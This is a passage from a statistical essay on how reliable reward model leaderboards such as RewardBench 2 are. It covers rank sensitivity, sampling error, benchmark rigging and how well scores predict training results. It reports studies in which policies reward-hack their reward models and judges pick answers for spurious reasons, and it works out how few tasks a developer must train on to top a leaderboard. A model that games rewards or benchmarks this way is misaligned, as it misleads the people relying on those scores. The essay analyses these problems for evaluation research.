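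| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 9 | 7–15 | 7–13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 8–15 | 7–12 |

Five of these models stay in the top eight under every rule. For the others, the exact place depends mostly on how the scores are combined. University league tables have the same weakness. *Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) tested two of the best-known tables and found that conclusions about single universities and countries were unsound, while comparisons between large regions such as Europe and the USA were more reliable. Reward model rankings are probably also safer to read as broad groups than as exact places.

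The leading Skywork model comes first every time, but without Precise IF it leads LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b by only 0.08 points, which is within the rounding of the published scores. With Precise IF included, the lead is about two points, nearly all of it from getting 19 more of the 160 Precise IF prompts right. A developer who uses code to check the kind of constraints Precise IF tests has no reason to prefer the Skywork model to LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b on these scores.

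Gemini 2.5 Pro rises to 2nd without Focus and falls to 9th without Precise IF. Kendall's tau measures how closely the old and new orders agree across the whole list. It is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Leaving out Safety changes the RewardBench 2 order least, with a tau of 0.91, and leaving out Ties changes it most, with a tau of 0.75.

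### Varying the choices together

Three choices are enough to show what we can miss by varying only one at a time. Weights can be equal for every domain or for every prompt, the mean can be arithmetic or geometric, and the index can use all six domains or leave one out. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 combinations, few enough to calculate them all instead of sampling. The table gives the rank of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each (own calculation).

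| Weights and mean | All six | No Factuality | No Precise IF | No Math | No Safety | No Focus | No Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per domain, arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Per domain, geometric | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Per prompt, arithmetic | 14 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Per prompt, geometric | 9 | 9 | 18 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

Gemini's median rank is 7th, with a range from 2nd to 20th. Changing only one of the three choices from the published method never puts it below 14th. It falls to 20th only when changes are combined. Weighting by prompt reduces the influence of Math, where Gemini is best, and dropping Math removes the rest of that influence. The leading Skywork model ranks first in all 28 cells.

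### Finding the choice that causes the spread

Sensitivity analysis splits the variance of a rank among the choices of method. For a rank $Y$ and a choice $X_i$, the first-order Sobol index is $S_i=\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X_i])/\operatorname{Var}(Y)$. This is the same formula as the main effect, with a choice of method in place of a domain score.

In the table above, Gemini's average rank is 4.4 across the 14 cells that weight by domain and 12.2 across the 14 that weight by prompt. The variance of those two averages is 15.4 and the variance of all 28 ranks is 32.3, so the first-order index of the weights is 15.4/32.3 = 0.48.

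First-order indices leave out interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. The total index includes them:

$$S_{Ti}=\frac{E\big(\operatorname{Var}[Y\mid X_{\sim i}]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the choices except $X_i$. To calculate it for the weights, hold the type of mean and the set of domains fixed, and take the variance of the two ranks that differ only in their weights. The average over all 14 such pairs is 18.8, which gives 18.8/32.3 = 0.58. The gap between 0.48 and 0.58 is the part that the weights contribute jointly with other choices.

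The next table compares these results with the handbook's for the Technology Achievement Index. The handbook's figures explain the average shift of all 23 countries, while the others explain a single model's rank.

| Choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first-order | Gemini 2.5 Pro, total | Technology index, first-order | Technology index, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting method | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
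| Leaving out a measure | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Aggregation rule | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Expert who sets the weights | not varied | not varied | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Normalisation | not varied | not varied | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the technology index, the first-order sensitivity indices add up to only 0.50, so half the variance comes from interactions. The weighting method has a first-order index of 0.04, but its total index, which includes interactions, is eight times as large. The Netherlands ranked high under a geometric mean with weights from budget allocation, and low under pairwise majority with weights from pairwise comparisons. For Gemini, interactions account for only 12% of the variance.

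A builder who can settle only one disputed choice should settle the one with the highest first-order index, because that narrows the ranks most on average. If a choice has a total index near zero, any option will do. In the handbook's example, normalisation had a total index near zero, and the aggregation rule had the highest first-order index. When the handbook repeated the analysis with arithmetic means only, the ranks became much steadier.

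The weighting is the most important choice to settle for Gemini. Choosing weights by domain removes the two lower rows of the table and narrows Gemini's range from 2–20 to 2–9. The aggregation rule matters little here only because the list contains two fairly similar means. Adding the minimum to the list would raise the aggregation rule's index.

Larger analyses can't calculate every combination of choices. The handbook's method instead recalculates the index about $n(k+2)$ times, where $k$ is the number of choices and $n$ is in the hundreds or thousands. This is easy for a table of 21 models and six domains, where each recalculation takes a fraction of a second.

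### Sampling error is a separate problem

So far the domain scores have counted as exact. They come from a limited set of prompts, however, and another set of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 160 items and 50% accuracy, as in Precise IF, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/160}$, or 4.0 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many items. For the leading Skywork model, the standard errors are 0.6 points in Focus, 0.8 in Safety, 1.7 in Factuality, 3.1 in Math, 3.7 in Precise IF and, treating the Ties score as a plain percentage, roughly 3.9 in Ties.

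The composite is the mean of six independent scores, so its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(C)=\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{SE}_k^2}\approx 1.1 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the three small domains. A 95% interval for the Skywork model runs from about 82.0 to 86.2, which just includes the second-place score of 82.1. The models ranked 8th to 15th are within 1.4 points of one another.

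Overlapping intervals exaggerate the doubt about which of two models is better, because both models answer the same items. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Let $b$ be the share of items that only model A gets right and $c$ the share that only model B gets right. The difference between their scores is $b-c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

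The gap between two models' scores comes only from items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. In Precise IF, the top Skywork model leads LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b by 19 of 160 items, or 11.9 points. If the two models succeeded and failed independently, they would differ on about 78 items, and the lead would have a standard error of 5.4 points. If they differed on only 39, with Skywork right on 29 and LMUnit on 10, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and the same lead would be much stronger evidence that the Skywork model is better.

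The same applies to the composite. The two models' scores differ by 2.05 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is 1.5, so the lead could easily be chance. If the models' results on individual items had a correlation above about 0.5, the lead would be significant at the usual 5% level.

Anyone can check which of these is closer to the truth, because Stanford AIMS Lab's item-level results on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues are public. They cover 1,824 items, 41 fewer than the number of prompts in the paper. The simplest method would be a bootstrap, which draws items at random with replacement within each domain, uses the same draw for every model, recalculates the ranks, and repeats the process a few thousand times. This gives each model a second range of ranks that reflects only the choice of items.

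Keeping the two ranges separate is useful because adding test items reduces the sampling error but doesn't resolve a disagreement over whether Safety should count for a sixth or a third.

### What such tests found on language model leaderboards

Researchers have tested leaderboards for general language models more often than those for reward models. An early study, *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), ranked 11 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. It then changed details that should not matter, such as the symbols that label the options, the position of the right answer, and the way the evaluator extracts the model's choice. Models moved by up to eight places. With so many questions, the standard error of a score is only about 0.4 points, so random variation in which questions were selected can't explain shifts of that size.

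In one experiment on three MMLU subjects, shuffling the answer options moved five of the 11 models, and Yi-6b fell from 3rd to 9th. The experiment used only about 300 questions, so some of the smaller moves may be noise. The two best models kept their places, and other changes to the prompts barely affected the ranking.

Parupudi (2026, *There Is No Neutral Harness*) ran a larger version of this test. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combined one of six option orders with one of four prompt formats. The other two ignored what the model wrote and picked the option whose text had the highest probability under the model. All 26 resemble methods in published evaluations, and none was designed to cause errors.

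The model gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. On average, a configuration's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.42 with the reference ranking, which means that about 29% of model pairs swapped places. Four different models came first at least once:

| Model | Configurations won | Median lead, in questions | Reference rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 16 | 181.5 | 1 |
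| qwen3-14b | 8 | 98.5 | 6 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| llama3.3-70b | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two wins could easily have gone the other way, and the total of four winners depends on the questions, since removing one of the four source tests reduces it to three. The split between the top two models is much firmer. Changing only the option labels from letters to digits replaced gemma4-31b with qwen3-14b at the top under all six option orders. Excluding the two probability-based set-ups still leaves 24 configurations with two clear winners.

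Parupudi also compared neighbouring models on the questions that both answered consistently across formats, either always right or always wrong. In all 11 pairs, the two models scored the same or nearly the same on these questions. This shows that their order depends on questions where the format can change the answer. It doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because only 72 to 336 questions per pair passed the filter.

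Conventional reward models avoid much of this because they score each answer separately, without lettered options. Language models acting as judges, which make up five of the top ten entries on RewardBench 2, are more exposed. Nobody has published how much their ranks would change under other prompts.

Some rankings hardly change when the scoring method does. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, scored 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that require calls to outside data tools. Their overall score is the plain mean of nine metrics, six of them scored by a language model acting as judge. To test the ranking, they left out each metric in turn, gave the groups of metrics equal weight, and replaced the mean with the median. Kendall's tau with the published ranking never fell below 0.974, so at most one pair of models swapped places, and the top three stayed the same. Replacing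 the judge with a model from another developer swapped two pairs.

Leaving out one RewardBench 2 domain changes the ranking far more, with tau as low as 0.75, partly because each of its six domains carries more weight than each of FinTrace's nine metrics. The models also differ. FinTrace's overall scores run from 0.41 to 0.79, and its strong models are strong on most metrics, so reweighting changes little. The RewardBench 2 table contains only leading models, which are within 12 points of each other and whose domain scores are almost uncorrelated. Cao and colleagues also varied the aggregation one step at a time and did not try geometric means or min-max scaling, so their test was milder than the handbook's.

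### How many tasks a developer must train on to reach the top

The tests above assume that nobody is trying to influence the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026) considers a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's own tasks so that the model ranks first. It calculates the fewest tasks needed under four aggregation rules.

For the arithmetic mean, the calculation is simple. Suppose a benchmark has $m$ tasks and the model trails the leader by $\Delta$ on average. Let $G_{(1)}\ge G_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the points it could still gain on each task, largest first. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which

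$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)}\;\ge\; m\,\Delta .$$

The best strategy is to start with the tasks the model does worst on. If models are ranked by median score, the developer only has to raise the model's scores on enough tasks above the best rival's median. Under pairwise majority, the model has to match or beat every rival on at least half the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. It gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties.

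The study applied these rules to two published sets of results, trying to promote each model in turn. The table shows the number of tasks required for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU: 22 models, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard: 4,507 models, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

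Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because the number of places a model can gain on any one task is limited. Under the arithmetic mean, a huge gain on a few weak tasks counts in full toward the average.

These medians describe typical models, most of which are far from the top. The developers with the most to gain already have a strong model, and for them the rules differ less. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough for 0.98% of models under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, so pairwise majority does best by that measure.

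The study favours the developer by assuming that training on a task always produces a perfect score on it and never harms performance elsewhere. Real gains may be partial and may lower scores on other tasks. The study also proves that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since ordinary optimisation software found exact solutions for both benchmarks.

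First place on RewardBench 2 is also easy to take by the same standard. Thirteen of the 20 models behind the leader would each move into first if they had a perfect score on Precise IF and their other scores stayed the same, though that domain has only 160 of the 1,865 prompts (own calculation). LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b would need only 20 more correct answers in Precise IF to take first. If the leaderboard ranked models by their mean rank instead, a perfect score in a single domain would not put any of the 20 first.

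Switching to ranks would bring back the drawbacks that led HELM, the leaderboard behind the MMLU results, to replace mean win rate with mean scores in 2025. A leaderboard that keeps the arithmetic mean can limit the damage with fewer drawbacks by adding items to its small domains and keeping some of them private.

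## How well leaderboard scores predict the results of training

A leaderboard has predictive validity if its scores predict how well reward models do their job. Without it, a leaderboard is of little use, even with sensible weights and private test items. Researchers measure predictive validity by using many reward models for the same job and comparing the outcomes with the scores. RewardBench 2's composite score predicts the results of best-of-N sampling well, but it does not predict PPO results once the obviously broken reward models are excluded.

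### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling. The policy, Tulu 8B SFT, is at an early stage of post-training. It generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests covering mathematics, programming, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and open-ended chat. All the reward models chose from the same answers, so any difference in the results came from the reward models.

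The composite score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result. Of the domains, factuality predicted the average best, probably because invented facts spoil answers to many kinds of request. Math scores predicted results on the mathematics and programming tests especially well. Two of the seven tests, IFEval (instruction following) and PopQA (factual recall), were harder to predict, but they also correlated weakly with the other tests, so the problem may not lie in the benchmark.

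The correlation is probably weaker than 0.87 for a developer choosing among good reward models, because the 113 models have a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation. The team also deliberately used a weak policy. When they tried three stronger ones, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the reward model's choice mattered less, and results on the different tests stopped correlating even with each other.

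### PPO and the lineage of the reward model

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for PPO, always starting from the same policy and using prompts from the Tulu mix. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests before training, and DPO on the Tulu preference data would have raised that average to 60.3. The table groups the reward models by base model and training data.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
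|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or both mixes | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, weak on purpose | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point difference in composite score had no visible effect on the policies. The best policy scored 60.7, and its reward model scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, the second-lowest of the nine.

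The Llama-based reward models scored highest but produced much worse policies. The one that scored 72.9 produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely above the starting point. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. The difference in lineage is small, because Tulu 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in post-training.

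Nobody has established why this happens. The same reward model did best of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling, where it scored answers from the same starting policy. So it can rank the answers the policy writes before training, and the problem must come from how training uses the scores or from the new answers the policy writes during training. The policy may have learned very little, or it may have learned to write answers that score higher without being better. The published averages don't show which of these happened.

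The two reward models trained only on Skywork data have the right lineage but also produced weaker policies. Malik and colleagues attribute this to mismatched prompts, since these reward models learned from Skywork prompts and PPO used Tulu prompts. That explanation fits better than poor judgment of facts, though two runs are weak evidence for it. Both models score 62.9 on Factuality, but one of the nine reward models in the first row scores only 57.3 there, and its policy still reached 60.2.

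The correlation between the composite score and PPO results depends almost entirely on which reward models are in the sample (own calculations).

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three weak ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine in the first row above | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The correlation of −0.72 arises because the Llama-based reward models happen to have both the highest scores and a different lineage from the policy, not because a higher score harms training. Among the nine models that share the policy's lineage, the correlation is −0.26, which is too close to zero to mean anything with so few runs. A very low score is still a useful warning, since training with the reward model that scored 6.1 lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

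Other benchmarks don't predict PPO results any better. For the 14 reward models that aren't deliberately weak, PPO results correlate at −0.81 with scores on the first RewardBench, −0.72 with both RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE, and −0.29 with the human preferences part of PPE (own calculations).

All 17 runs started from one policy with 8 billion parameters. The team used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO. The experiment therefore did not test reward models from more distant families, such as Qwen or Gemma.

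### Human votes on policies trained with DPO

An older experiment used human votes to measure the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE and tested it on nine popular reward models with high RewardBench 1 scores. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs.

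Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which. The pool also included three Llama models that had not had this training. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024, and the team converted the votes into Arena scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | Accuracy on PPE's correctness items |
|---|---|---|
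| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 61% |
| *None (starting policy)* | 1178 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 31 points higher than its 20-billion-parameter model. But the top score is only 44 points above the bottom one, which corresponds to winning about 56% of the votes, and each score has a 95% interval of about ten points either way.

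RewardBench 1 scores had weak or negative correlations with these results. This suggests that the old leaderboard was a poor guide for choosing among top models, but it doesn't show that the scores were useless over their full range. The team picked nine models that already scored well, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations.

Accuracy on human preferences, the share of pairs that a reward model orders as the voters did, was the best predictor among PPE's own measures, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Whether a reward model could rank 20 known language models correctly overall had almost no connection with the outcome. This makes sense because DPO learns from individual pairs.

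### Do weak domains do more damage than the average suggests?

PPE also directly tests compensability, or whether strong domains can make up for weak ones. Frick and colleagues converted the scores in six categories of prompts, including hard prompts, coding and mathematics, to z-scores. For each reward model, they then took a quantile of its six z-scores instead of the mean. Quantile 0 is the score in the weakest category, 0.5 the median and 1 the score in the strongest.

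Lower quantiles predicted better on nearly every measure. For accuracy, the correlation with the Arena scores peaked at 0.80, at a quantile near the bottom of the range. The authors suggest that a policy can exploit any weak domain of its reward model during training. This is the main argument for limiting how much high scores in some domains can compensate for low scores in others.

Nine reward models are too few to show that low quantiles improve the prediction. A correlation of 0.80 from nine points has a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.96 (own calculation), which includes the 0.77 that PPE reached without low quantiles. A single model can also change the correlation a great deal. Removing Athene-RM-70B lowers the correlation between average accuracy on the correctness items and the Arena scores in the table from 0.60 to 0.33 (own calculation). The team tried many quantiles and measures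 on the same nine outcomes, so the best of them would probably predict less well on new models.

The training method is another problem for the authors' explanation. In this experiment, DPO learned from a fixed set of answers that the policy had written before training. The policy could pick up a reward model's errors from those pairs, but it couldn't find more by generating new answers during training, as it can in PPO. Weak domains should therefore matter most in PPO, but the PPO runs for RewardBench 2 show no sign of this. The lowest-scoring of the nine matched reward models gets only about 31 in both Precise IF and Ties, yet the policy trained with it still averaged 60.2 over nine tests. That average could hide damage in one area.

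PPE's rule uses the weakest *standardised* score, and on RewardBench 2 this can rank a model very differently from the weakest raw score. Every model's lowest raw score is in Precise IF, and by that score Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 2nd of the 21 published models. By lowest z-score it ranks last, because its Focus score is about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean (own calculation).

### Two judges with equal scores and opposite results

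Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks: 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human preferences. (The RewardBench 2 figures are higher than on the leaderboard because the team split each item into three pairs.)

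The team then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with reinforcement learning. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

One possible explanation is that a judge can prefer the right answer for a bad reason, such as its use of a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then check whether the judge's written reasons matched it. On RewardBench 2, the reasons did not match in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy trained with a judge that favors bulleted lists can learn to write more of them, and the judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not show this.

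A stricter measure combines the two checks by counting the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. RRM-32B scores 56.0% on this measure and Qwen3-14B scores 70.2%. Across the judges in the study, the measure correlated at 0.92 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2. The gap was even larger on the other two benchmarks.

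Much of this contrast seems to come from one failed run. The paper lists average results for six policies trained with the other judges, all Qwen3 models or the team's own variants of them. For these six, ordinary accuracy correlates with the results at 0.66 and the stricter measure at 0.81 (own calculation). In one exception, the team trained Qwen3-14B further to give correct verdicts, and its stricter score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.2% to 62.5%, but the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

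The measure also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges against them. Two sound explanations for the same verdict can differ, as the authors acknowledge. The measure also can't be applied to conventional reward models, because they give no reasons to check. Even so, the collapse of the RRM-32B run is hard to dismiss, since RRM-32B's benchmark scores did not distinguish it from Qwen3-14B.

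### Later evidence

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on a benchmark of individual preferences. Each item has two answers of similar general quality, but only one meets a particular user's wishes. They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model graded the results against each user's wishes.

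The benchmark's ranking of the six reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. For two older personalised test sets, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor is too strong, because a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about one time in four. The narrow confidence intervals they point to are for accuracy scores, which come from about a thousand pairs per subject area, and more pairs can't make up for having only six reward models.

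Current training pipelines make it harder to trace results to the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a sequence of reinforcement learning stages. A reward model supplied the scores in the first stage, which trained general helpfulness. Later stages covered precise instructions, mathematics, programming and software engineering, and the mathematics stage used rules to check the results. The paper reports that the reward model stage also improved reasoning, partly by making answers less wordy. Over the whole sequence, the 8B model gained 17.9 points on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and 5.9 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. These gains combine the effects of all the stages, so they can't serve as a test of the reward model. A reward model's Math score also matters less in such a pipeline, because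 the reward model doesn't grade the mathematics.

### What no choice of weights can repair

A reward model's domain scores are the same whichever policy a developer wants to train. Changing the weights could help if the leaderboard balances Safety and Math poorly, but it can't add relevant information that the domain scores lack.

Lineage can make leaderboard rankings disagree with training results. Among reward models trained on both data mixes, the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beats the best one built on Tulu 8B SFT in every domain except Safety, where it trails by 0.2 points. A leaderboard would have to give Safety more than 83% of the weight to put the Tulu-based model ahead (own calculation). Yet for a Tulu policy, the PPO results favour reward models built on Tulu.

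A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's answers can differ greatly from its accuracy on the policy's own answers, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They trained five reward models for a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, each on a different mix of the policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences so that they could measure accuracy exactly. The table shows three of the five models, along with ArmoRM and an altered copy of it.

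| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| ArmoRM with its scores pushed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

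Of the three trained models, the one with the best accuracy on the fixed dataset has the worst accuracy on the policy's own answers. In these experiments, reward models like this trained policies poorly, and the policies tended to reach high scores without really improving.

Some of the errors in RewardBench 2's test items also differ from those a reward model has to catch during training. More than half of the items collected for Factuality include wrong answers from models that were told to make subtle errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models catch these planted errors more easily than natural ones, which are the kind a policy makes in training.

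However, testing on the policy's own answers doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built test sets from the answers of four language models, including the policy. The policy's own answers predicted PPO results slightly better than the original RewardBench answers did, but predicted best-of-N results worse. Razin and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion because they created their reward models differently. Wen's team made its reward models differ by reversing a random share of their training labels, which should make a model worse on all kinds of answers. Razin's team varied which answers the models learned from, so the models made errors on different kinds of answers. Razin's design is closer to a developer's situation because publicly available reward models also differ in their training data.

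**Low reward variance.** The last column of the table shows how widely each reward model's scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to write, after the team put all the reward models on a common scale. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect this spread. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often, and A is better. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but its variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.16.

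The policy learns much more slowly from the first of these reward models. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_y$, and a higher value makes the answer more likely. The effect of that parameter on the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the answer and $\bar r$ the average reward. If all likely answers have scores close to the average, every one of these terms is close to zero, and training has almost nothing to push on.

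Razin and colleagues proved that this slowdown also holds for ordinary language models. If $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. In the example above, the minimum time is about 12 times as long for the reward model with close scores. It follows, for the simple kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow where training with a very inaccurate one is fast, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

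The experiments support this. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Averaging reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of answer gave the highest correlation, 0.94. Early in training, optimizing some of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than optimizing the true reward directly.

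These correlations come from six reward models, one of which the team had altered to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative sign is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. The advantage of high variance also faded in longer runs, where gains from the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench 1 scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the best policy depended on the starting policy. Training with the lowest-scoring model, which had the highest variance, raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this gain to carry over to the true reward.

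Reward variance also helps explain why leaderboards predict best-of-N so much better than PPO. Best-of-N keeps the answer with the highest score, whether it leads by 0.02 or 0.8, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. In RewardBench 2, only the Ties score depends on the gaps between scores, and it measures them on the benchmark's answers, so it can't be used to determine the reward variance for a particular policy.

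**Reward models with the same accuracy can make different errors.** Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and treated each in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They measured how much of the possible improvement a policy missed when it trained on a substitute. Accuracy predicted this loss moderately well, with a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses.

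To see why, suppose first that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Let $d$ be the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the true reward. If selection raises the score by one point, the true reward then rises by $d$ points on average. The accuracy on random pairs is

$$a=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}.$$

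Wen's team solved an equivalent equation numerically. At 75% accuracy, half of every point gained is real, and at 90% about nine tenths is. If all errors were like this, accuracy would be enough to predict the loss.

In experiments with reward models of similar accuracy, sampling more answers per prompt noticeably lowered the true reward of the selected answer in some cases but not in others. This is probably because real errors aren't independent noise. A reward model that makes occasional random mistakes can have the same accuracy as one that always overrates long answers, but only the second has a consistent error that a policy can exploit.

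The same study casts doubt on choosing domain weights to suit the intended use. In best-of-N sampling, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, much higher than accuracy in any other category. Under PPO, this correlation fell to 0.15. The study suggests that different types of prompt influence one another when a policy trains on them together.

### When developers aim at the leaderboard

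Leaderboard scores can become less predictive over time as developers choose training data to improve their rank. Test items may also get into the training data by accident (contamination), and a reward model can then do well on those items because it was trained on them.

Contamination and optimisation for the benchmark both seem to have affected the first RewardBench. Ai2 has frozen that leaderboard, which carries a warning that many of the top models had trained on AI-generated data with unintentional contamination. Malik and colleagues compared models' scores on the two versions of the benchmark. The scores were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself without tuning them to either version. They suggest that outside developers may have optimised for version 1.

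That reading is plausible but not the only one. The team's own reward models share a training method and include some that are weak on purpose, which raises the correlation. It is 0.97 for the 17 models used in PPO and still 0.90 without the three weak ones (own calculation), so the wide range of scores explains only a small part of it. Outside reward models differ much more in design, which alone could weaken the correlation. Version 2's items are harder and have four answers instead of two, so the drop of about 20 points from version 1 isn't evidence of contamination either.

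Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 had never been public before its release. The 0.87 correlation between its scores and best-of-16 results was therefore measured on reward models built before anyone outside the team could tune models to those prompts. Now that the prompts are public, repeating the experiment with reward models released since then would show whether the scores still predict best-of-16 results as well.

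## Choosing a reward model for a particular training run

Developers have to choose a reward model before anyone knows how well it will train their policy. A leaderboard gives them each model's overall rank and its score in each domain, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether to rely on the rank or the separate scores.

### One number or a profile of scores

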